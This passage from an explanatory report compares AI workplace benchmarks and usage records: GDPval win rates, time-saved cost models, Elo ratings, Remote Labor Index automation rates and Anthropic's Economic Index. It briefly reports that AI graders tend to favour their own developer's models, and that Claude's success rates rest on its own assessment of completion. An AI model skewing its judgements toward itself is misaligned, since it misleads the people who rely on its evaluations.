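If the 220 public tasks were a random sample of such work, the margin of error on the overall score would be at most about 7 percentage points, which is small compared with the rise from 47.6% to 84.9%. The score for a single occupation is much less precise because it rests on only five public tasks. If the model goes from losing every comparison on one of those tasks to winning every one, the occupation's score rises by 20 points. Patwardhan and colleagues publish win rates by occupation, but a careers service should not use them to steer someone from one job to another.

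Because expert grading is slow and expensive, OpenAI also built an automated grader, an AI model that compares deliverables in place of a person. It uses a rubric, a list of criteria that experts wrote for each task. Its judgments matched those of human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points below the rate at which the experts agreed with each other.

When many people grade, their individual tastes partly cancel out, but if one AI model does all the grading, any bias it has pushes every result in the same direction, and more grading doesn't help. OpenAI's automated grader runs on GPT-5, and it agreed less with experts when judging capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. They also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks as unsuitable for automated grading, including some that need internet access. They still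 recommend human experts and don't regard the automated grader as a full substitute.

### Vague requests and bad failures

The golf club's request specified the files to use, the reader and the format. Many real requests are vaguer. To test the effect of this, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, and struggled especially to work out the context.

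The team ran this experiment on an earlier version of the public tasks, so its win rates are not comparable with the main ones. The experiment also had no human comparison. A professional who received only the short request would probably do worse too, although they could phone the client with questions. It is safest to assume that GDPval scores apply to work that somebody has already defined well, and that a model could perform noticeably worse in a disorganised office.

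In other ways the scores may make models look worse than they are, because a losing deliverable can still be usable. The team asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to human ones. In about 48% of ratings, the expert found the work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were catastrophic. The "catastrophic" label covered work that would do serious harm if used, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In the remaining 23%, the new expert thought the model's work was better.

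The 3% may matter more to a regulator than everything else in the benchmark, because a slightly dull report and a dangerous medical recommendation count equally as losses in a win rate.

### Turning a win rate into time saved

GPT-5 finished the tasks about 90 times faster than the experts, but this ignores the time people spend checking the work and redoing it when it isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore model a more realistic arrangement. An expert has the model try the task once, reviews the result and, if it falls short, does the whole task personally. The expected time is:

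expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the model's time, R the review time and H the time the expert needs to do the task alone. The last quantity, w, is the model's win rate without ties, which stands in for the chance that the expert accepts the work. On the public tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R 109 minutes. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the calculation is:

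4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

Dividing 404 by 360 gives 1.12. A model that works 90 times faster than the expert makes the expert only 1.12 times faster.

Using the model saves time only if the expert time it spares, w × H, exceeds the 113.5 minutes spent on the attempt and the review. That requires a win rate above 113.5 ÷ 404, or about 28%. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would have slowed the experts down. The table applies the formula to other win rates, using GPT-5's times.

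| Win rate without ties | Expected time (minutes) | Speed compared with the expert alone |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 467 | 0.87 times |
| 28% | 404 | 1.00 times |
| 39% | 360 | 1.12 times |
| 60% | 275 | 1.47 times |
| 85% | 174 | 2.32 times |
| 100% | 114 | 3.56 times |

Even a model that always won would make the expert only about 3.6 times faster, because the review would still take almost two hours. At a win rate of 85%, review takes up more than half of the total time. Above that rate, checking the AI's work faster could save more time than improving the work itself.

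The speed-up of 1.12 times depends heavily on the cost model's assumptions. In one of the paper's tables, experts estimate that the public tasks take 9.5 hours on average, well above the 404 minutes (6.7 hours) in the model. Using 9.5 hours raises the speed-up to 1.24 times and lowers the break-even win rate to 20%. The model also leaves out review of the human's work, which many firms would do. Adding the same 109 minutes of review whenever a person does the task raises the original speed-up to 1.20 times.

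The standard a firm sets for accepting work makes a bigger difference. The formula assumes that the expert redoes everything that fails to beat a professional's work. If the expert instead redid only bad or catastrophic work, that would be about 29% of the 61% that didn't win, or 18% of all deliverables, based on the severity ratings. The expected time would drop to about 185 minutes and the speed-up would rise to 2.2 times.

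Patwardhan and colleagues also consider an expert who keeps asking the model to try again until the result is good enough. For GPT-5 this gives a speed-up of 1.39 times, assuming each new attempt has the same chance of success. The team thinks this assumption understates the model's chances, since the expert can correct the prompt after each failure. But a task the model has already failed is probably harder than average, so a second attempt might succeed less often.

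None of these figures includes the cost of serious mistakes. If 3% of losing deliverables are catastrophic, up to one in 55 of all deliverables would be catastrophic at GPT-5's win rate. An expert who spends 109 minutes on a review should catch most of these. A firm that skips the review to save time might not, and in medicine or law one such error could outweigh the time saved on all the other deliverables.

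### Ranking models against each other

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses the 220 public tasks in its own benchmark, GDPval-AA. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, every model uses the same scaffold and can take up to 250 turns on each task. AI judges, rather than human experts, then compare anonymous submissions from two models. For example, a judge might compare two one-page stage plans for a touring band, a task shown on the company's *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, and pick the better one or declare a tie. The three judges are models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which should reduce the effect of any judge favouring its own developer's models.

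The company turns the results into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison, and a lead of 100 points raises that chance to 64%. Adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change these predictions, so the company has to fix the scale by giving one competitor, the anchor, a set rating. In version 2.1 the anchor is DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, which implies that it would beat the anchor about 82% of the time.

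Small gaps in the table mean little. The next two models, from Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 1857 and 1856, and all three ratings had a margin of error of about 26 points. A model's effort setting could matter more than the choice between these leaders. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1830 at maximum effort and 1753 at a lower setting.

Comparisons over time are more likely to mislead, because the scale has changed repeatedly. The first version had a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.2 led it with 1428, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. In early June 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Opus 4.8 in first place with 1890. Later that month, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 2, which set human performance at 1000, used a panel of judges and raised the limit on turns from 100 to 250. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1638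 on this version. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed how it sampled comparisons and re-anchored the scale again.

The 252-point drop in Claude Opus 4.8's score in June did not reflect a decline in the model's performance. Someone who compared the leading scores of early June (1890) and November (1866) would conclude that the best AI had become slightly worse at office work, when it had almost certainly improved.

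To connect the two versions' ratings reliably, the company would have to run a group of older models under the new rules and compare their results in both versions. Subtracting 252 points from all the old ratings would correct only for the change of anchor. The judges and the limit on turns also changed, and either change could help some models more than others.

Elo ratings that only compare models with each other also can't show whether a model's work is as good as a person's. A model rated 1866 usually produces better work than one rated 1600, but they could have these ratings whether both were far better than a professional or far worse.

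Version 2 partly addressed this by setting human performance at 1000. GPT-5.5 was rated 1531, which on the usual Elo scale would mean beating human work more than 95% of the time. OpenAI reported 84.9% for the same model, apparently including ties. Different scaffolds could explain some of the gap, and Elo predictions are less reliable when ratings are far apart. The AI judges may also rate AI work higher than human experts do. If so, anchoring the scale to human performance isn't enough, because the judges also need to apply the experts' standards.

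Version 2.1 replaces the human anchor with a DeepSeek model. Its ratings can help a regulator see quickly whether a new model outperforms the previous one, at a small fraction of the cost of expert grading. To compare AI with the people it trains, a ministry would still have to pay experts to grade work from both.

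## How well does AI do on whole projects and long workflows?

Customers often pay for a whole project rather than one well-defined document. Somebody who designs a ring or animates an advertisement has to choose the software, make every part and check that the parts fit together. On the best-known test of such projects, the share that AI completes to a professional standard rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. But results vary greatly between tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval but completed only 6.3% of these projects.

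### Projects bought from freelancers

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on 240 projects that professionals had already completed. The team, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. The team also added some projects it found elsewhere online.

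Each project has a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and the professional's deliverable. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. The whole set is worth about $144,000.

The team started from Upwork's 64 categories of work and ended with projects in 23. They left out physical work, anything that requires talking to the client or working in a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The remaining projects include 3D modelling, architecture, video, audio and graphic design. A high score would show that AI can complete many self-contained commissions, but not that it could replace a remote employee who spends half the day in meetings.

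### Would the client accept it?

Three trained evaluators compare the AI's deliverable with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's deliverable at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

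Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because nearly every project failed. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. Evaluations took 11.4 minutes on average, compared with over an hour for a GDPval comparison. That is long enough to reject an eight-second video when the client asked for eight minutes, but it may be too short to find a subtle fault in a nearly professional building plan. The team expects agreement to fall as AI's work becomes more complex.

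AI judges can't yet replace these evaluators. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) describes an AI judge that opened the files in real applications and inspected them as a client would. The Center adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on earlier models, then tried it on two newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could help track which model is ahead.

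In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right software and inspect the geometry, and today's AI is still weak at operating such software.

### From six projects to about 99

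An AI agent is a model that works through a series of steps using software tools. The best agent in October 2025, Manus, completed six of the projects (2.5%). Those six were worth $1,720 in total, about 1.2% of the value of all the projects, so they were cheaper than average.

In roughly 400 evaluations of the 2025 agents, poor quality was the most common fault, affecting 45.6% of deliverables. Of all deliverables, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had corrupted or unusable files, and 14.8% were inconsistent, for example showing a house that changed appearance from one view to the next. Some had several of these faults. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

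By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, almost four times the previous record of 4.17%. The gain came from better scaffolds as well as better models. Each agent now had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a powerful graphics chip when it needed one. A separate "critic" agent reviewed each deliverable, and the first agent revised its work until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 a project for Fable 5, which costs more to run, and $50 for the others. The Center for AI Safety found that the critic improved results.

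新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, reports that US export controls interrupted the evaluation of Fable 5 after 218 of the 240 projects, when the model's score was 16.1%. The 15.8% figure presumably includes the remaining 22. A government that tests another country's models could face the same interruption.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2's score equals about 99 of the 240 projects and appears to be the highest published by early December. The margin of error for a sample of this size is about 6 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the rise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, argues that this result alone shows the model can handle previously impossible tasks. That seems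 right for many freelance projects, although nearly three in five still fall short.

The automation rate counts a $50 logo and a $10,000 animation equally, so Mazeika and colleagues also calculate "autoflation", the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of completing all the projects if each goes to the cheapest acceptable worker, human or AI. Suppose the set has two projects, priced at $200 and $1,800, and AI can do the cheaper one for $50. The automation rate is 50%, but autoflation is only 7.5%. A finance ministry might care more about autoflation.

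In the July results, long projects were no harder for AI than short ones. Success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the hours a professional needed increased. AI still couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but it finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. Researchers often describe AI progress by the length of task a model can complete. This works well for coding, but a ministry can't assume that AI will take over short commissions first and long ones later.

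### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), led by the University of California, Berkeley, is based on the federal occupational classification rather than a freelance marketplace. It has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields where people work mainly on computers. By the team's count, the Remote Labor Index covers only 14 of these fields and GDPval only 16.

Professionals submit projects that took them days or weeks. Reviewers accept, reject or return each proposal, much as they would a conference paper. Engineers then turn the accepted ones into tests that run on a virtual computer, and a committee of experts checks the reference answer and the marking.

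Scripts do most of the grading, which makes the test cheaper to repeat but limits the tasks it can include. The team would accept "reproduce this game in a particular program", because a script can compare the maps and characters with the original, but would reject "design a role-playing game with monsters", because there is no right answer to check. Many tasks also have a condition that the output must meet to earn any marks. For example, a planned path for a cutting machine scores zero if it causes a collision, however accurate the rest of the path is.

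GPT-5.5 did best overall, getting full marks on 24.0% of tasks. Claude Fable 5 got full marks on 22.0% and cost about four times as much. On the 38 hardest tasks, no setup got full marks on more than one. These scores are probably out of date, since Fable 5.2 has more than doubled Fable 5's score on the Remote Labor Index.

Sun and colleagues also classified the failures of one agent, Claude Opus 4.7 running in Anthropic's Claude Code software. About three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, which the team attributes to a lack of specialist knowledge. Agents tended to write improvised scripts instead of using the profession's own software. About a third of the public tasks call mainly for programs with a graphical interface, but most agents rarely used them.

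Newer models are better at operating such programs. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes a task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. This improvement should help with the clumsy scripts, but not when an agent has misunderstood what an engineer wants.

### Office work in cluttered files

Other tests focus on office work. TheAgentCompany, an earlier one, set 175 tasks in a simulated software company and gave partial credit for reaching checkpoints. Later tests tend to use messier files and stricter scoring.

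APEX-Agents has 480 banking, consulting and legal tasks, each set among a large collection of files. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI judge marks the APEX-Agents results against rubrics, and that the test includes a measure called Pass^8, the share of tasks that a model completes successfully on all eight attempts.

Pass^8 penalises inconsistency heavily, because a model gets credit for a task only if it succeeds on all eight attempts. If a model has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task, its Pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 43%. With a 50% chance, it is only 0.4%, whereas a model that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest has a Pass^8 of 50%. Two models with the same average success rate can therefore differ greatly in whether a bank could rely on them.

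*OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on APEX-Agents. The model passed 9.4% of single attempts, and 19.4% after extra training on simulated office work. Leading models are much larger and presumably do better, but no model's Pass^8 (the share of tasks it passes on all eight attempts) can exceed its average success rate on single attempts.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) based *JobBench* on a survey in which more than 1,500 American workers rated how much they wanted AI to take over each duty in their occupation. The team chose 35 occupations with both a high average rating and high total pay, and wrote 130 tasks with the help of AI and people experienced in those jobs.

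Reporters most wanted to delegate checking facts against source material. In the JobBench task, the agent receives several years of water-quality data and official guidance. It has to find where pollution exceeded the limits, identify the communities at high risk and assemble material for publication. In GDPval's task for the same occupation, the AI has to produce an edited article from sources that someone has already gathered.

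An AI judge marks each JobBench task against about 36 yes-or-no criteria, grouped into chains. An agent earns credit for a chain only if it meets every criterion, so a correct conclusion based on a wrong calculation earns nothing. The final score is the average share of available credit, not the share of tasks completed. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score in May 2026, at 45.9% on the main set of 65 tasks.

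The other 65 tasks are easier, with fewer conflicting sources and no need to search the web. Agents scored 26 to 31 points higher on them, which suggests that finding and reconciling evidence causes much of the difficulty. Some model can usually do each part of the work. Li and colleagues pooled many runs by different agents and found that, for 95.4% of the rubric items, at least one run passed. That figure is high partly because they kept only tasks where the pooled runs covered more than 90% of the rubric. This removes faulty tasks, but it also removes work that no current model can do, so JobBench probably makes AI look more capable than a random sample of these duties would.

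Wei and colleagues also built their own test, OfficeTown Bench. They simulated 23 organisations whose AI "staff" passed work to each other, and turned some of the assignments into 406 tasks. A typical task includes 37 input files, and an agent must meet every required criterion to pass. In results from October 2026, GPT-6 Astra passed 74.4% of the tasks.

The table sets these tests beside GDPval. The scores come from different models and dates, so they do not rank the tests by difficulty.

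| Test | Source of tasks | Human hours per task | Grader | Pass rule | Best recent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals' work in 44 occupations | Half of public tasks take 5 or more | Experts in the occupation | As good as or better than the human's work | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly from Upwork | Median 11.5, mean 28.9 | Three trained evaluators | A client would accept it, and it is at least as good as the human's | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
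| Agents' Last Exam | Professionals' past projects in 55 fields | Hours to weeks | Mostly scripts | Full marks | 24.0% (GPT-5.5) |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and legal work | n/a | AI judge with rubrics | Success on all eight attempts | Small model only: 19.4% on single attempts |
| JobBench | Duties workers want to delegate | n/a | AI judge with rubrics | Every criterion in a chain; score is average credit | 45.9% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
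| OfficeTown Bench | Simulated organisations | n/a | Scripts and AI judges | Every required criterion | 74.4% (GPT-6 Astra) |

### Why one model gets such different scores

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval, 42.7% on JobBench, 24.0% on Agents' Last Exam and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. The model was the same, so the differences must come from the tasks, the scoring and how testers set up the model.

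All-or-nothing scoring can turn small omissions into failures. One task in ShellBench, a test of everyday errands, is to choose a restaurant that every guest can reach, afford and eat at. Of 531 attempts by various models, 522 chose the right restaurant but only 152 passed. Most of the other 370 failed only because they did not name the files that supported their choice. Koc and colleagues note that these attempts received the same mark as one that recommended a closed restaurant. A person comparing two deliverables, as in GDPval, might barely notice the missing file names.

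The more requirements a task has, the less likely a model is to meet all of them. Suppose each task has 12 requirements and a model meets each one 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, it completes only 54% of tasks (0.95^12) without a fault. Real errors tend to cluster in the harder tasks, so the share is usually higher.

The scoring rule can change which model scores higher. On OfficeTown Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 50.7% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Terra passed 39.4%. When Wei and colleagues gave partial credit for each requirement, Terra led 76.1 to 67.5. Terra did more of the work overall, but Opus more often finished everything. An employer with someone to finish the drafts might prefer Terra, while one who wants to send the work out without editing it would do better with Opus.

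Differences in the type of work probably explain the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index better than strict scoring does. Both benchmarks give AI credit for work that is as good as a professional's, so the Remote Labor Index's automation rate is comparable to a GDPval score that counts ties as wins. GDPval consists largely of office work such as reports, spreadsheets and slides, which models can produce by writing text and code. Many projects in the Remote Labor Index need 3D models, animation or sound, and the agent has to look at or listen to the result to know whether it is good. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents that could not check and correct their own work, especially in architecture and game development.

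Results for newer models fit this explanation. GPT-6 Astra passed 74.4% of tasks on OfficeTown Bench, despite the all-or-nothing rule, but only about 21% of projects on the Remote Labor Index. Its weakest area on OfficeTown Bench was design, at 56.3%. Even a strictly marked test of tasks like writing memos gives a government little evidence of how well AI can do the work of architects or video editors.

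Some of the remaining gap comes from missing context. GPT-5.4 scored 83.0% on GDPval, which supplies that context, but only 38.9% on JobBench, where sources conflict and the agent must work out which to trust. Part of this 44-point difference comes from JobBench's chained scoring rather than from missing context.

An employer's own tasks can be harder still. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. An employee knows the organisation's habits and past decisions, which may not appear in the files a model receives.

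Task length has a less consistent effect. Win rates in GDPval's early results fell as tasks got longer, but success on the Remote Labor Index did not. Longer work gives an agent more chances to make mistakes, but a long project made of familiar steps can be easier than a short one that requires judging how something sounds. The time a task takes a person is therefore, on its own, a poor guide to whether AI can do it.

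The mix of occupations in a test can change a model's average score even if the model performs the same on each type of work. For example, suppose a model succeeds on 80% of document tasks and 10% of design and media tasks. It would score 73% on a test with 90% document tasks and 10% design and media tasks, but 24% on a test with 20% document tasks and 80% design and media tasks. Both scores would be correct for their tests, but they wouldn't describe a country whose workforce has a different mix.

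Researchers disagree about which mix of fields to test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by economic size or from O\*NET. They argue that the most advanced models will matter most in a few valuable fields, because many ordinary tasks can't justify the cost of running them. Their own test covers 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. That makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but a labour ministry also has to plan for the clerks and property managers whose work the test omits.

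## What do records of AI use show about work?

Companies that run AI systems keep records of users' conversations, and several now sort them by job task and publish the totals. Unlike benchmark tasks, which researchers select, these requests come from users. The results cover thousands of tasks, but each company's data describe only its own users, and the results match a national survey of American workers only loosely.

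### From a private chat to a statistic

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that began in 2025, uses conversations with Claude to produce statistics about occupations. In one such conversation, an insurance adjuster might paste in a draft claim letter and ask for a friendlier version. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method.

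For the main analysis in the first edition, Anthropic sampled a million conversations from free and individual paid accounts. It left out business customers, so an adjuster using a company account would not have appeared. Claude classifies the conversations through a tool called Clio, which reports results for groups of conversations, so individual users' activity stays out of the published figures.

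Claude matches each conversation to a task in O\*NET. O\*NET lists many tasks, so Handa and colleagues arranged them in a tree. Claude picks a broad branch, then narrower ones, until it reaches a single task. The adjuster's letter might be matched to a claims task, but it might also be matched to a clerk's or an editor's, because the conversation usually doesn't reveal the user's job.

Claude also labels how the user worked with it, using five patterns. Two count as automation: "directive", where the user hands over the whole task, and "feedback loop", where the user mainly passes back results such as error messages. The other three, which count as augmentation, are refining a piece of work together, learning about a subject, and having Claude check something the user has written.

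The two can be hard to tell apart. In the index's June edition, Anthropic (2026) gives an edited email followed by a request to make it more casual as an example of a feedback loop, which counts as automation. By that example, the adjuster who reads the new letter and asks for a more casual tone is also automating, even though the exchange looks like refining the letter together.

Finally, the researchers add up the conversations for each task, drop any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five user accounts, and group the remaining tasks by occupation. The cut-off protects privacy, but it makes a task with 14 conversations look the same as one with none. It also makes the results depend on sample size. A task that comes up 10 times per million conversations would be dropped from a sample of one million but kept in a sample of two million, even though nobody had changed how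 they work.

### What the index has found

The first edition covered December 2024 and January 2025. Tasks from computer and mathematical occupations made up 37.2% of conversations, and tasks from arts, design, entertainment, sports and media made up 10.3%. Handa and colleagues classed 57% of conversations as augmentation and 43% as automation.

About 36% of occupations showed some AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, but only about 4% showed it in at least three-quarters. For physical therapists, the share was a quarter. Their tasks that appeared in conversations included research and patient education, but not hands-on treatment.

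That last figure depends heavily on whose conversations researchers examine. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) applied a similar method to WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and estimated the share at 0.4%, a tenth of the earlier estimate. The two studies covered different users and matched conversations to tasks differently, so the gap between their estimates is little help in judging how much AI is used in the average occupation.

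In the newest edition, from June 2026, Anthropic samples conversations continuously instead of relying on seven-day samples, as it did in earlier editions. The continuous data show how misleading a single week can be. Tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A sample from that week would have made AI look unusually important to accountants, although many of the people asking were presumably filing their own returns. Personal use also rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

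Anthropic now also records what each conversation produces. Among work conversations, 20% produced a document or report, 9% an explanation and 7% an email draft. These categories may be more useful to a training ministry than the occupational labels, because a conversation shows that Claude wrote a report even if it doesn't show who wanted one.

The way people work with AI depends on the product they use. The median chat that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, a tool built mainly for programming, the median session that produces one has a single human prompt. On average, people give Claude more freedom in Claude Code, and about two-thirds of the difference comes from delegating more on the same kinds of work. A rise in the share of automated use from one edition to the next may therefore be partly due to users moving between products.

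### Observed exposure

Counting conversations shows which tasks people use AI for most, but not how much of an occupation's work they use it for. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic introduced a measure of this called observed exposure. It combines records of Claude use with beta, Eloundou and colleagues' score based on whether AI could halve the time a task takes.

A task counts as covered if AI could in theory speed it up and people use Claude for it enough in work-related contexts. Automated use gets full weight and augmentation gets half. Massenkoff and McCrory then average the results across each occupation's tasks, weighting each task by its estimated share of working time.

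The table shows a simplified calculation for an imaginary occupation with four tasks.

| Task | Share of working time | Could AI speed it up? | Use of Claude | Adds to theoretical exposure | Adds to observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | Yes | Automated | 40 points | 40 points |
| B | 30% | Yes | Augmentation | 30 points | 15 points |
| C | 20% | Yes | Too little to count | 20 points | 0 |
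| D | 10% | No | None | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | | 90% | 55% |

The gap between theory and use is 35 points. Task C accounts for 20 of those points because hardly anyone uses Claude for it. The other 15 come from task B, which people already do with Claude's help.

In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure was 94% and observed exposure was 33%. Massenkoff and McCrory conclude that AI is far from reaching its theoretical potential. That is probably right, but the scoring rule exaggerates the gap. An occupation in which people used Claude to help with every task, but never to automate one, could not score above 50% on observed exposure. The records also leave out use of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini.

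The measure can also overstate AI's reach, because a task with enough use to count gets the same credit whether a few dozen people use Claude for it or most of the profession does. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%, and data entry keyers scored 67%. These figures don't measure what share of those workers use AI or what share of their output AI produces.

About 30% of workers were in occupations with no observed exposure, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. Tasks classed as suitable for AI in the older ratings accounted for 97% of Claude use.

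### How Microsoft and OpenAI sort their records

*Working with AI*, by Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), tried to measure how useful AI is for an occupation as well as how often people use it. The study analysed 200,000 American conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from January to September 2024. It matched them to 332 work activities that many occupations share, such as responding to customer inquiries. A conversation could match several activities.

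The researchers identified the work activities in the user's goal separately from those the AI performed. When someone asks for help with a broken computer, for example, the user is trying to fix the computer and the AI is giving technical advice. In 40% of conversations, the two sets shared no activities. The distinction suggests where AI might take over a task and where it might help a worker do it.

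Each occupation gets an AI applicability score, which adds up the following product over all its activities:

coverage × completion × scope × weight

Coverage is 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05% of use and 0 if it doesn't. Completion is the share of the activity's conversations in which the AI finished what the user asked for. Scope is the share of those conversations in which the AI showed it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. The weight is the activity's importance to the occupation.

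Suppose an occupation has three activities, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first has a completion rate of 0.8 and a scope of 0.6, so it adds 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24. The second adds 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3, or about 0.11. The third adds nothing because it is too rare in the data. The score is about 0.35, the same as the real average for people who sell services. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate one score for user goals and another for AI actions, then average the two.

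Media and communication workers had the highest average score, at 0.38, while home health aides and nursing assistants scored 0.04. The ranking was similar to the one from Eloundou and colleagues, with an employment-weighted correlation of 0.73. Scores were only weakly correlated with wages (0.13), which casts doubt on the idea that AI matters mainly to well-paid professionals.

Some results look odd. Legal support workers, a group that includes paralegals, scored 0.06, the same as construction helpers. The cut-off may be the cause, because an activity that users of a free chatbot rarely attempt adds nothing to the score, however well AI does it. Tomlinson and colleagues warn that the scores depend strongly on the cut-off and are more useful for ranking occupations than as absolute values. BLS uses the scores in its exposure groups, although the data are more than two years old.

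OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, by Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and others, shows a different mix of work from Claude's. National Review reports that writing made up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025, and that in about two-thirds of all writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to change their own text. Only 4.2% of all messages were about computer programming. Anthropic's 37.2% for computer and mathematical tasks covers a broader category and leaves out conversations unrelated to any job, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Even so, the gap is too large for a government to treat either company's users as typical.

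### Did the AI do the work well?

In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) began to estimate whether Claude succeeded at each task. It also estimates how long a person would need without AI. Anthropic gets both estimates by asking Claude a standard set of questions about each conversation, so the success rate is "Claude's own assessment of completion" (Business Data Solutions, *Anthropic Economic Index*, 2026).

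A transcript is often poor evidence of the quality of the work. If the adjuster's letter offers the wrong amount, the conversation will probably still look like a success, because the adjuster may find the mistake an hour later in another program, or the policyholder may find it a month later.

Even people struggle to judge success this way. Tomlinson and colleagues cite a check of their completion measure on WildChat conversations, in which agreement between human raters was only 0.25 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Agreement between the AI classifier and people was 0.29 and 0.12. Averages are more reliable than single judgments. Work activities with high completion rates also tended to get more thumbs-up ratings from users, with a correlation above 0.75, although users can be pleased with work that an expert would reject.

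Estimates of time saved have a similar weakness, because the company's records end with the conversation and leave out any time spent checking the work afterwards. That checking can take up much of the time saved, as it does in GDPval's cost model.

Anthropic's June edition linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to samples of their sessions. Of these users, 86% said AI had made them faster, 82% said it had widened the range of work they could do, and 69% said it had improved quality. Anthropic excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions during the few weeks it examined. People who found that AI slowed them down may have stopped using it, so these percentages are likely higher than they would be among all workers who have tried it.

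### Checking the records against a survey of workers

The survey in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) is the best available check on the chat records. David Deming worked on both this paper and OpenAI's study, so the survey's criticism of chat records comes partly from someone who has used them.

The team used a nationally representative online survey of Americans. Nobody can answer questions about thousands of tasks, so workers first give their detailed occupation and then see the ten most important work activities that O\*NET lists for it. They select the activities they regularly do, and then those for which they have used generative AI. The adoption rate for each activity is the number of workers who have used generative AI for it divided by the number who regularly do it. The team asked these questions four times between August 2025 and May 2026,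 and activities with high adoption in one round tended to have high adoption in the others.

Bick and colleagues compared the survey results with chat data from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot. No two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. The three companies' records therefore differ from each other about as much as they differ from the survey, and faults in the survey alone can't explain the mismatch.

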